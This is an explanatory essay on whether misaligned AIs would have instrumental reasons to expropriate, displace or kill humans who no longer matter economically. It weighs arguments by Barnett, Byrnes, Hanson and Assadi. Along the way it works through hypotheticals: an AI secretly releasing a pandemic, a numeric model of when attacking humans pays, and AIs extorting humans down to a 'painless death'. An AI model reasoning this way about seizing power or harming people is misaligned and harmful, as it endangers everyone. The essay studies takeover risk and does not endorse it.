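# Would advanced AIs have reason to harm humans who no longer matter economically or politically?

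## What it means for humans to lose relevance, and what counts as a reason to harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some work that only people used to do, and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build systems that outperform people at most of it. If they succeed, AIs might do most of the work in the economy and make most of the decisions in firms, governments and armies. Humans would then depend on AIs far more than the reverse. Philosophers, economists and AI safety researchers disagree about how AIs would treat people in that position. People without power are easy to harm, but they do not obstruct anyone, and an attacker may gain little from harming them.

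The disagreement is about whether an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare would have motives to harm humans that follow from those goals. The question is easier for an AI that hated humans, which would want to hurt them however little they mattered, or for one that cared about them and would want to protect them.

### Work, power and property

A group's *relevance* is how much others depend on its work, money, votes or force. Its *holdings* are what it owns, such as land, capital, energy and materials. People who talk about humans "becoming irrelevant" often conflate three changes: human work might stop earning much, human votes and weapons might stop deciding anything, and humans might end up owning little. Any of these can happen without the others.

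A wealthy pensioner who has retired to a country where she is not a citizen can own a lot and still have little relevance. She has not worked for twenty years, cannot vote there, and could not fight off a burglar, but she owns a large house and shares that bring in more each year than her neighbours earn. Economists call someone who lives on income from property a rentier. A conscript in a poor democracy owns almost nothing, but he is relevant because his generals need soldiers and his politicians need votes.

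People with money can remain economically relevant because others depend on their spending and saving. A pensioner's grocer depends on her custom, and companies that raise funds from investors depend on savers like her. Dependence on savers may not last, though. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model an economy in which workers save part of their wages and those savings pay for part of the next round of automation. Eventually, the income from machines and AI yields enough saving to pay for all of it. Edhan and Hellman call this point automation breakaway. Past it, the builders of automation no longer need workers' savings, and in the model a forward-looking investor starts reducing the project's reliance on those savings earlier, while they are still useful.

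Soldiering and policing are jobs too, so they may also be automated. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) lists national security and policing, along with food and energy production, as likely examples of work that an economy needs in order to keep growing. In his model, computers eventually take on all work of this kind, even if some people still do it beside them. Rulers who don't need human soldiers or police have less reason to keep them loyal. Humans could well lose their economic and military relevance together. Ownership is a separate matter, because automating a job doesn't in itself change who owns the machine that does it.

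### Why wages might shrink to a small share of income

The *labour share* is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and companies. In an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the labour share had been roughly 60 per cent for several hundred years. US government figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) show a fall from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, though Imas told Patel that the share may not have fallen at all under constant accounting rules. In either case, workers still received a large share of income after two centuries of mechanisation. Trammell attributed this to machines always having needed people somewhere along the supply chain. Even for computers and electronics made in the United States, he said, only about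 half of the value goes to capital when the work behind the parts and factory equipment is counted.

Full automation would remove that need. The simplest form of the argument, which Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives, is that if machines can do everything people do and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than the workers, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

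Restrepo's model puts a formula to this. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. Once that knowledge exists and computing power is plentiful, no firm will pay a worker more than it would cost to have computers do her job. Her wage therefore has a ceiling, while the stock of computers keeps growing. Let H be the computing power needed to reproduce all human work, and Q the economy's total stock of it. The labour share can be no higher than

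H / (Q + H),

which approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo values a human brain at up to 10^18 calculations per second, so ten billion people come to about 10^28. By his figures all of today's computers together manage about 10^21, which is far less. He also cites an estimate that the total could one day reach 10^54. That number is very speculative, but the argument does not need it, since at 10^30 the ceiling on the labour share is already about 1 per cent.

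Workers can receive a tiny share of income and still be well paid. Restrepo shows that, in his model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people do today, they would earn what they earn now. A competitive economy already allocates workers so that no such move could raise output, so they must produce and earn at least that much where they are. The proof fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He still concludes that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world if we stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of all people did.

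The main reason to doubt that the labour share will fall to zero is that people want some things *because* a human provides them. Imas makes this case in *What will be scarce?*, which describes a "relational sector" of teachers, nurses, therapists, performers and others whose presence is part of what the customer pays for. He draws on the history of farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. As food became cheap, people became richer and spent the difference on other things, increasingly on services. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, spending could shift towards the relational sector in the same way. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall but denies that it will reach zero.

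A small piece of mathematics in Forethought's essay shows how strong this effect could be, even for people who care only mildly about the human touch. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods, L the quantity of human services, and a consumer's satisfaction

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can give a consumer up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services at most one. But once she has plenty of machine-made goods, the value of one more falls faster than the quantity rises. Prices follow that value, so total spending on these goods falls. With labour (L) fixed at one, the labour share of income rises from 9 per cent when capital (K) is one to almost 99 per cent when K is ten.

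Imas also has experimental evidence for this preference. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. When a print was one of a kind instead of one of many, bids rose by 44 per cent for human-made work and 21 per cent for AI-generated work. But art is a favourable case, and the experiment can't show how people would spend budgets many times larger than today's. A commenter made a similar point about Imas's evidence from rich households, arguing that studying a nobleman in medieval England wouldn't reveal what an ordinary American spends on human service.

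Forethought instead expects the taste for human services to slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it. In the formula above, machine-made goods are a fixed list that people tire of, but inventors keep adding to the list. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their income on singers. Singers still receive a negligible share of income, because people buy newer goods such as cars and telephones. Similarly, nobody else can make Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Human services also take up the customer's time, and people give up more for an hour at a concert when the other ways to spend it have greatly improved.

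A second, more technical reason for doubt comes from Edhan and Hellman's model, in which AI also makes people more productive at the tasks they still do. If that effect is strong enough, labour income can stay significant even close to full automation, and average pay in the remaining jobs can rise while the number of jobs shrinks.

Forethought's case looks stronger for the long run, mostly because it does not require guessing today what people will want to buy. It is still a prediction about tastes and inventions that do not exist yet, and Trammell himself told Patel that it could go either way. But the answer matters less to how AIs would treat humans than one might expect, because a labour share that settled at 3 per cent, or that survived only because a few entertainers earned fortunes, would leave most people's work almost as unimportant as a share of zero. Humans may also insist on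 a human barista, but, as Patel pointed out, machines do not. Humans would therefore sell these services to one another, while spending some of their money on machine-made goods. AIs would depend on these humans only if the humans also owned something that AIs needed.

In Restrepo's model, most income goes to the owners of computing power, and he suggests that governments could redistribute that income or treat computing power as a public resource. If humans own the computers, they could all live like pensioners, with rising incomes and no jobs. If they do not, they would have no work that anyone needs and no property to live on.

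### Instrumental reasons and misaligned AI

An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it helps achieve another goal. A man who wants to visit his sister has an instrumental reason to buy a train ticket, though he doesn't want the ticket for its own sake. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles. An AI trying to prove theorems and an AI trying to sell shoes would both benefit from more money and computers, and neither could make further progress once someone switched it off.

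Joseph Carlsmith (2021) builds on this idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, hypothesizing that capable, strategic AIs would by default have instrumental reasons to gain and keep power. Whether they would actually seek it, and how much, is disputed. Having a reason to do something also doesn't settle whether to do it, since there may be stronger reasons against it. A shopkeeper has an instrumental reason to rob the shop next door, because he would get the money in the till, but in most places he has much better reasons not to. The question here is therefore whether AIs' reasons to harm humans would outweigh their reasons not to.

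A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users meant it to have. Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from incompetence with the example of an AI that its designers built to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, it has the right goal but has pursued it badly. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a poor presentation. A misaligned AI need not be malicious towards people. It might only lack the restraint that decent developers had meant to give it, so any restraint it showed would have to come from its other goals and its circumstances.

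### Four kinds of harm

Harm to humans can take at least four forms, and they call for different motives. The pensioner can illustrate all of them.

Someone who doesn't hate her has reason to kill her only if he gains from her absence, for instance because she could testify against him. Someone might instead expropriate her, which means taking her property without her consent or fair payment. A thief wants what she owns, so if he can get the shares transferred, he gains nothing more from her death.

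Displacement as a side effect requires no intent to harm the person displaced. A company might build a reservoir that floods the valley where a woman lives, or its waste might ruin her well. The company would build the same reservoir in an empty valley. Such displacement can kill, and at the scale of a whole planet it could kill everyone, but the deaths would not serve any of the builder's purposes.

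Harm through neglect requires even less motive. Nobody takes anything from her or builds on her land, but the only firm that makes her heart medicine stops making it because too few patients are left to justify production.

Killing people or seizing their property makes sense only if the attacker expects to gain more than it loses. Displacement requires only that an AI has some use for the space or materials and no sufficient reason to work around the people there. Neglect happens whenever keeping people alive takes resources and nobody who could provide them has a reason to. So even if powerless humans were not worth attacking, they would still be exposed to displacement and neglect unless AIs had a positive reason to spare them or provide for them.

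### Two routes to irrelevance

Humans might lose their relevance suddenly, through a *takeover*, in which AIs seize effectively all power by force or deceit. They might also lose it gradually, as AIs replace them in the economy, culture and government without seizing power. This second route is called *gradual disempowerment*, after the title of a 2025 paper. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) focuses on takeover but accepts that the second route is possible, because people might use AIs so widely that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand or steer.

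During a takeover, humans still have armies, courts and off-switches, so they are obstacles, and an AI seeking power has an obvious instrumental reason to disable them. The question of whether AIs would harm humans who no longer matter arises mainly during the gradual route and after it. By then humans are no longer obstacles, but they may still own a great deal. The two routes can also combine, since AIs that gained most of their power peacefully could seize the rest.

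Bales distinguishes several things that disempowerment might mean. The scenario here starts with *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It could end in *incapacitation*, in which people lose the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build good lives. The pensioner, who has a comfortable house but no vote in her adopted country, is disenfranchised there but not incapacitated. Bales notes one way disenfranchisement could lead to something worse. At present, people who care whether humanity survives make many important decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

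## The argument that weakness makes humans both easier to harm and less worth harming

Humans with no say over armies, courts or off-switches would be easy to harm. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts this, but argues that harming them would achieve very little. He first made the argument on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on a January 2024 essay. The essay argued that a powerful misaligned AI would disempower humans whatever its goal, because humans want the same resources and can fight back.

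Barnett replied that AIs could become far richer than humans by selling their work honestly, without overthrowing anything. Getting rid of humans would take some extra effort and resources, and by then humans would be too weak to be worth the trouble. He compared the essay's view to a claim that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has an instrumental reason to steal from a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens his power. The worker is too weak to be a threat to Bezos.

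Barnett (2024) gave a fuller version that December in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He was defending legal rights for AIs, such as the right to own property, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had challenged him with an example. In it, an AI has a contract with some humans who manage their part of it badly, and the AI would expect to double its wealth if they fell ill and died. It can secretly release a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Even if being caught meant losing everything, the AI would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average, so Byrnes expects it to go ahead.

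Barnett argues that in the short run, humans still control most of the physical world, so a pandemic would disrupt the economy and the survivors would retaliate. In the long run, humans could do much less to retaliate, but also much less to obstruct AIs. He compares them to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of his readers' plans, so nobody has a reason to work against them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who hated their policies might have such a reason. Barnett concludes that the smaller and less influential a group becomes, the easier it is to eliminate, but "the less important it becomes to do so".

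This doesn't fully answer Byrnes's example. The humans in it may be weak, but they have a contract, and the AI wants them dead because the contract lets them slow it down. Property can have the same effect. A farmer with no vote and no gun can delay a railway by refusing to sell a field, as long as the courts uphold her title. Humans would stop being obstacles only once they had lost this kind of influence too, or once AIs could easily work around it.

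### What humans would still have that AIs want

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion accepted that humans would be harmless but still expected them to fare badly. The participant imagined many AIs slowly taking over the economy, obeying the law as far as other AIs enforce it and caring about humans roughly as much as people care about flies. In this scenario, humans would eventually have almost no leverage and almost nothing to trade, and AIs would get much more from mining cities for raw materials than from human labour.

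Barnett responded that humans would have leverage through the capital they owned, or through arrangements such as pensions, which already support old people whose work no longer earns much. But ownership gives leverage only while others honour it. A shareholder can influence a company because its managers and the courts recognise her shares. If they stopped, her shares would give her no protection, and the company's factories would still be worth taking. Barnett's answer therefore depends on AIs having a reason to keep honouring human property. He thinks they would have one, because they would want their own property to be secure.

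Two other online essays explain why taking people's resources becomes more attractive when their labour is no longer needed. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that the land people live on can be worth more than their labour, so the stronger side may gain more by taking the land than by trading. A horse, similarly, can be sent to a glue factory when its work is worth less than the hay it needs to live. *agi and war* gives the example of the United States conquering Mexico and killing its people. Today, that would destroy the labour that makes trade with Mexico valuable. If AIs did the work, the United States could replace the Mexicans and their machines with copies of its own AIs and keep the natural resources.

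The peaceful half of Barnett's picture also drew the objection that AIs might not get rich by selling their labour, because companies could keep training new AIs to compete with them and push down what each one earns. An AI that earned little would have less to lose by breaking the law. Barnett replied that people face competition too, and this doesn't generally give them a strong reason to kill or rob those who are weaker.

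### The argument as a formula

The considerations on both sides fit into one line:

net gain = threat gain + resource gain − cost of fighting − precedent cost

The net gain from attacking is relative to peace, in which AIs leave humans alone and deal with them lawfully. An AI that cares only about its other goals does better by attacking if the net gain is positive and by keeping the peace if it is negative, even though it would win a conflict.

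The *threat gain* is what an attacker gains because the victim can no longer hinder it. It depends on what humans can do, and may be very large while they can, for example, switch an AI off, outvote it or bomb its data centres. Salib and Goldstein (2026), on whose work Barnett draws, argue that under today's law humans and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side did, each side's best choice would be to disempower or destroy it permanently, even though the conflict would do both great harm. Barnett claims that this motive fades as humans lose influence.

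The threat humans pose to AIs would probably fade gradually. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) describe a long continuum between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over the world. They put Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could just switch it off but it couldn't conquer humanity either. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where humans can still notice problems and correct them. Throughout that period, an AI that doesn't want to be corrected would have something to gain by removing humans as a threat.

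The *resource gain* is what an attacker gets by taking the victim's holdings, or by using the space and materials the victim occupies. It depends on what humans own and where they live, not on their influence. An attack also ends trade with the victims, so what AIs would have obtained from them in peacetime has to be subtracted. This deduction may be large while human work is valuable. Once the work is worth nothing, the only deduction is for property that humans would have sold or rented out.

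The *burden of fighting* is the damage, risk and effort of overcoming resistance, including from anyone who defends the victim. It falls as humans lose weapons, soldiers and allies. The *precedent loss* is what an attacker loses because others now trust the rules less. For instance, other AIs might no longer want to lend to an AI that robs humans. This loss depends on how onlookers react, so it doesn't necessarily shrink when the victim is weaker.

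Losing influence therefore affects two of the terms in opposite ways. It reduces the threat gain, which is a reason to attack, and it reduces the cost of fighting, which is a reason not to. If humans had no influence at all, both would be close to zero and the formula would come down to

net gain = resource gain − precedent cost.

Barnett's comparison with Bezos is persuasive partly because it obscures how little Bezos would gain by robbing a minimum-wage worker, who has little money as well as little power. Police and courts also protect the worker, so robbing him would expose Bezos to worse consequences than the worker himself could inflict. Bezos's time is also scarce, and petty theft would take him away from running his businesses. An AI that could cheaply run another copy of itself might not have that reason to ignore small sums.

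### A worked illustration

Made-up numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose the world's total wealth is 1,000 units. Humans own a share s of it, and their power matches their wealth, so a group that owns a tenth of everything also has a tenth of the power. Leave the threat gain out, and let

- the resource gain be 1,000s, so that a successful attacker takes everything humans own;
- the cost of fighting be 2,800s²;
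- the precedent cost be 5, whatever the size of the victim.

The square in the cost of fighting reflects an assumption that large groups are disproportionately hard to beat, because they have more weapons and can also hold out for longer. A group one tenth the size offers a tenth of the loot but costs only a hundredth as much to fight. The results are:

| Human share of wealth and power | Resource gain | Cost of fighting | Precedent cost | Net gain |
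|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 700 | 5 | −205 |
| 20% | 200 | 112 | 5 | +83 |
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 5 | +67 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.28 | 5 | +4.7 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.003 | 5 | −4 |

An AI would gain from attacking humans if they held between about 0.5 and 35 per cent of everything. It would not gain if they held more, because they would be too strong to rob, or less, because they would have too little to steal. The gain would be greatest, at about 84, if they held roughly 18 per cent. Humans who went from owning most things to owning almost nothing would pass through this range, so an AI with nothing to gain from attacking at the start could gain from it later.

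The exact figures are arbitrary, but some features of the result don't depend on them. One is that weakness alone doesn't determine whether an attack pays. Weakening humans from 50 per cent to 10 per cent turns the attacker's loss into a profit, but weakening them further, to 0.1 per cent, turns the profit back into a loss.

The shape depends on the assumption about fighting. If the cost of fighting grew in proportion to the victim's size, robbing a weak group would cost as much per unit of loot as robbing a strong one. With a cost of 1,400s, an attacker would never come out ahead. With a cost of 500s, it would come out ahead against every group with more than 1 per cent. Large groups also appear safe partly because the calculation leaves out the threat gain. A threat gain of more than 205 would make attack worthwhile even when humans held half of everything, which is why some people worry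 most about an attack while humans are still strong.

### Why small groups need a fixed cost

When humans hold very little wealth, only the precedent cost protects them. Without it, an attack on humans with 0.1 per cent of the wealth would gain an AI 1 unit and cost it 0.003. That profit is tiny for an AI with hundreds of units, which gives some force to Barnett's remark that there is almost no point in killing weak humans. But a purely instrumental AI compares the gain with the cost of getting it, however rich it already is, so even a tiny profit would be a reason to attack.

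A precedent cost that shrank along with the victim would do little to protect very small groups. Suppose it were 50s, where s is the human share of wealth. It would be 5 units when humans held a tenth of the wealth but only 0.05 when they held a thousandth, and attacking the smaller group would gain about 0.95. Very small groups are safe only if the attacker's loss stays roughly the same however little the attacker takes. A bank clerk who steals £20 from a customer, for example, may lose her career, just as she would for stealing £2,000.

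Even a fixed precedent cost protects small groups only if an attacker incurs it each time. If a hundred separate human communities each held 0.1 per cent of the wealth and could not help one another, an AI that robbed one of them would lose about 4 units. If it robbed all of them at once and incurred the precedent cost only once, it would collect 100 units, spend less than 1 on fighting and come out about 95 ahead. The protection therefore depends on how much an attacker can take in one breach of the rules, and a law that let AIs seize all human property would count as one breach.

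Economic growth could work in humans' favour. In a discussion under Leong's (2024) post, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett said that the more or less default outcome was for humans to receive less than 1 per cent of world income while enjoying a high standard of living. Suppose the economy in the illustration grows a hundredfold, to 100,000 units, while humans keep property worth 100. Their share drops to 0.1 per cent, but the loot is still 100 units, so a precedent cost of 5 would no longer protect them. If the precedent cost also grew a hundredfold, to 500, an attacker would lose about 400. That may be a reasonable assumption, because an AI in a larger economy would have more trade and credit to lose if others stopped trusting it.

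An attack may also be no easier to organise when the victim is weaker. Leong's post recommended a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett objected that many possible coalitions of humans hold more than 99 per cent of the world's wealth and could in principle overpower everyone else. They don't try, largely because they are not organised as groups, and AIs might not be either. Dung replied that a single united agent with enough power and no regard for human welfare would plausibly try to take control, but that the outcome was hard to predict if AIs were not united or not completely indifferent. Organisation is also likely to matter less as humans get weaker, because a single strong AI might then be able to overpower them without a coalition.

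In the same exchange, Barnett said that powerful groups mostly refrain from preying on weak ones because war is expensive, and that moral constraints matter less. This is in tension with his case for the safety of powerless humans. If the cost of fighting is what restrains the strong, much of that restraint disappears when the cost falls, unless some other cost replaces it. The computer engineer Wei Dai thought that empathy must explain part of the peace among humans, given how often they have gone to war. If he is right, AIs without any concern for humans would lack that restraint too.

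### Rich and powerless humans

The illustration so far gives humans power in proportion to their wealth. This is unlikely to hold if AIs take over soldiering and policing while people keep their shares and land. If humans own 20 per cent of everything but have only the power of a 0.1 per cent group, an attacker gains 200 in resources and loses about 0.003 from fighting and 5 from the precedent it sets, for a net gain of about 195. That is more than twice the best result an attacker could get against humans whose power matched their wealth.

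In this position, the precedent cost is almost all that protects humans, and it would have to rise from 5 to nearly 200 to make attack unprofitable. An AI would have to expect robbing humans to cost it the equivalent of a fifth of the world's wealth. If 20 AIs shared the loot equally, each would get only 10 units, so a precedent cost of a little over 10 would be enough to deter each of them. But if they all agreed to the robbery, they might not trust one another any less afterwards.

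The pensioner from the previous section is in the same position. A burglar would rather rob her than a poor neighbour with two large sons. She is safe because the police treat a burglary at her house as seriously as any other and because her bank does not hand over her shares to whoever asks for them, not because she is weak.

Humans could be in this position for a long time if they owned the computers that earn most of the income in Restrepo's model. The more of that property they kept while losing their power, the more an attacker would gain by taking it. Giving it up wouldn't make them safe in any useful sense, because they would have nothing to live on. They would be better off with some power to defend their property, or with protectors who would lose a lot if anyone seized it.

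AIs could also use the threat of an attack to extract at least as much as they would gain from carrying it out. If an attack would bring an AI a net gain of 195 units, it could accept any payment above 195 instead. Humans who own 200 might agree, since they would otherwise lose everything. Byrnes raised this kind of deal in his exchange with Barnett. He pointed out that war would become less damaging and less risky for AIs over time, while living humans would have less and less to offer. The terms would get worse until, in the extreme case, AIs offered humans a painless death if they did not resist, which in theory would still be better for both sides than a war humans were certain to lose.

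Barnett answered that AIs would create so much wealth that even extorted humans would be no worse off than if AIs had never existed, and could still have something like a comfortable retirement. He admitted that he had not fully defended this. A larger economy doesn't by itself improve the terms a defenceless group can get. An AI that could take everything with almost no effort or risk would need another reason to leave humans enough to retire on.

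### From "they could" to "they would"

Barnett's argument is strongest against people who think it is enough to show that AIs could kill everyone. An act that takes little effort or risk still needs some benefit to be worth doing. Most adults could safely kick over a child's sandcastle, but they have no reason to. If humans had no property, no influence and no home on land that anyone else wanted, making AIs a thousand times more powerful would give the AIs no more reason to harm them. Anyone who predicts an attack on such people has to explain what the attacker would gain.

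In later comments, Barnett criticised the common assumption that a much more powerful party will wipe out a weaker one instead of trading with it. He gave the example of mosquitoes, which would be very difficult to eradicate without damaging the environment, but which people could cheaply supply with stored blood from cattle or pigs if they agreed to stop biting. Humans would be better off with this deal even if they cared nothing for mosquitoes, but they can't make it because mosquitoes can't negotiate. Barnett answered the objection that technology will eventually make eradication cheap by saying that it may make blood cheap too, so the objector has to explain why the cost of killing would fall faster than the cost of trading.

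The mosquito example works as a reply to the claim that a large gap in power is enough to rule out trade, but it fits harmless humans less well. Mosquitoes could offer to stop biting, and people would pay them because the bites are a nuisance. Humans who could not hurt AIs would have no such offer to make. Mosquitoes also own nothing that people want, so people gain no property by killing them. With humans, an AI would have to compare the little it would lose by seizing a city with the value of the land and metal it would give up by leaving the city alone.

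Wild animals are a closer comparison, and Barnett raised them himself. People who clear forests displace the animals there as a side effect, because protecting them would be expensive. Barnett gave three reasons to expect AIs to treat humans better:

- Humans can talk, plan and make agreements, so AIs could include them in their institutions in a way that people cannot include deer.
- AIs may adopt norms against harming less capable agents, because newer AIs could one day overtake them.
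- Humans may enhance themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and so keep up with AIs.

The ability to make agreements would make humans easier to spare. A builder could pay the residents of a valley to move, whereas deer have to fend for themselves. But somebody must still want to pay, and the residents' ability to sign a contract doesn't give the builder a reason to offer one. Norms that protect outdated AIs could provide that reason if they also covered humans. Enhancement would help mainly by making humans relevant again, so it would do little for people who stay as they are. Humans who became strong enough to compete with AIs could also become a threat to those AIs.

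## The case that shared law would protect humans who have no power

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would most want. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop that same week mostly accepted powerful robots but thought it very important to give them the right values. *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson's post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that both groups missed the main point, and compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. Few emigrants would look for a nation of short and sickly people, or study surveys of the locals' values. Most would want good, cheap products and protection from thieves. A retiree choosing a country would care less about whether the locals wanted her skills, but just as much about whether they would rob her.

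Hanson expected humans to be in the retiree's position once robots became far more capable. Humans would have few skills to offer, so they would mostly need robots to respect their property. He thought people could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. The world would be rich enough that even a retirement income would buy people a comfortable place in it, though not a central one.

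Sharing the same law matters because it gives the stronger party something to lose. Suppose one land registry records every title in the country where the pensioner has retired. If officials start deleting entries, her neighbours have reason to worry about their own. But if a separate office handled foreign pensioners, the government could close it without touching the neighbours' titles.

In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson added that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with others who look and act differently. The two sides only have to be similar enough to use these methods. A reply to him, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that shared values would in principle be far better. You gain from trading with the world economy, but you would gain much more if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing you. Hanson's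 proposal is therefore most useful as a fallback in case AIs turn out not to share human values.

Hanson's 2009 post doesn't explain why robots would keep applying the law to people who could no longer enforce it. Matthew Barnett and Guive Assadi have both tried to give a reason.

### Why robbing one group could alarm the rest

People over 80 own a lot and mostly don't work, but younger people don't band together to take their money. Barnett's explanation is that if they did, everyone else would worry about being next. He expects AIs to have the same worry, because they too will "get old" as newer models overtake them.

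One critic replied that a single theft barely affects a norm, so each AI might as well steal before the others do. Barnett answered that the critic had confused two kinds of theft. If one AI robs one human, it breaks an ordinary law and the police deal with it. Taking every human's property would require a collective decision, much as a country would need one to seize the savings of everyone over 90. An AI taking part in such a decision would know it was helping to set a rule, and it might not want to live under that rule later.

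Many elderly people also have children who love them, and in democracies they can vote. Humans might lack these protections among AIs. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Assadi tries to set such protections aside by asking why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. Seizing it would be illegal, but the other 49 states are enough to change the constitution, and they could easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make them all fear for their own property, and then work and invest less.

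Dividing one American's trillion dollars among all the others would give each of them about $3,000. Anyone who took the money would then live in a country where a large enough majority could vote to take everything she had.

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Within a few years, Lenin gave up trying to abolish property.

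Assadi's figures don't separate the effect of expropriation from that of the civil war, which Russia was fighting straight after the First World War. They also describe a government robbing people whose work it needed. Peasants who expect soldiers to take their surplus grain will plant less, but taking a retired landlady's rents doesn't shrink the harvest. If AIs took the property of humans who produced nothing, output would fall only if *other AIs* became afraid and worked or invested less. War Communism suggests that such fear can greatly reduce output, but not that robbing people who produce nothing would cause it.

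Assadi also argues that respect for property isn't a human instinct, which matters because AIs might lack human instincts. Among hunter-gatherers, he says, the group expects a skilled hunter to share his kill. If he refuses, the others ridicule and shun him, and may eventually murder him. Large societies protect private property because this helps strangers coordinate, and AIs could find it useful for the same reason. But the hunter-gatherers also show that people can live under a different rule for a very long time, so AIs that wanted rules would not have to choose ours.

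### Putting a number on the precedent

The earlier illustration used a made-up precedent cost of 5 units. Assadi's argument suggests a way to calculate it. Let *h* be the value of everything humans own divided by the value of everything AIs own. Suppose the AIs seize all human property and divide it in proportion to each AI's existing wealth. An AI with wealth *w* then gains *hw*.

The seizure also shows every AI that majorities sometimes take everything from a minority. Suppose this raises the chance that our AI will one day lose all its wealth by Δp. Its expected loss is Δp × *w*, so it does better by refraining if

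Δp > h.

When humans own 1 per cent as much as AIs do, an AI is deterred from seizing human property if doing so raises its risk of losing its own by just over one percentage point. When humans own 20 per cent as much, the risk must rise by more than 20 points. If the AI would also lose its share of the seized property, the threshold is slightly lower, at h / (1 + h), where h is human property as a fraction of AI property. That is 16.7 points in the second case.

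The AI's own wealth cancels out, so under this division the same increase in risk would deter a rich AI and a poor one. Under an equal division, an AI with a tenth of the average wealth would gain ten times as large a fraction of what it owned as an AI with average wealth, and at h = 1 per cent it would take a rise in risk of ten percentage points to deter it. The weakest AIs, which have the most reason to fear a precedent, might then also gain the most from the robbery relative to their wealth.

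Assadi mentions a second loss, which the AI would suffer even if nobody robbed it later. If others stop working and investing because they are afraid, there is less to buy. Suppose this lowers the value of everything the AI owns by a fraction *d*. The AI then refrains from robbing humans, roughly, if Δp + d > h. If humans owned 1 per cent as much as AIs, a 2 per cent fall would by itself make robbing them unprofitable.

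So the argument works best for humans who own a small share of a large economy. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever humans do, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. As *h* falls, AIs need less fear of the precedent to leave humans' remaining property alone. The argument works worst for humans who have lost their power but still own a great deal. If they owned a fifth of everything, they would own a quarter as much as the AIs, and the precedent would have to add 25 percentage points to each AI's risk of ruin to protect them.

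The calculation assumes that an AI cares only about expected wealth. An AI that valued its first million more than its second would refrain at a lower risk, while one that planned to spend most of its money soon would refrain only at a higher risk. If only a tenth of its wealth would be left by the time anyone might rob it, a one per cent gain today would offset a ten-percentage-point increase in that later risk.

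Δp is also the increase in an AI's risk of being robbed by stronger AIs, not the total risk. An AI that already expects them to rob it, whatever happens to humans, loses little by helping to rob humans. The argument works only if later AIs follow the example of earlier ones. If AIs in 2100 will decide whether to rob their predecessors purely by comparing the gains and losses at the time, sparing humans in 2070 does not protect the predecessors.

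### Robbing only those who produce nothing

Filan's main objection was that AIs could keep property rights only for those who do useful work. Property rights encourage people to work and invest, but they wouldn't have that effect on humans who produce nothing. He could also easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, whereas a very capable AI might not imagine itself in a human's. An AI with a job could decide that it isn't threatened when those without jobs are robbed, in which case Δp would be close to zero.

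Assadi replied that no AI can count on keeping its job. He imagined three kinds of AI, A, B and C in order of increasing ability, working in an economy where humans no longer do. One day the A AIs will probably be useless too, but they will still own the property they accumulated while they were working. They will then be in the same position as the humans, so they have a reason to object now to a rule that lets others liquidate the useless.

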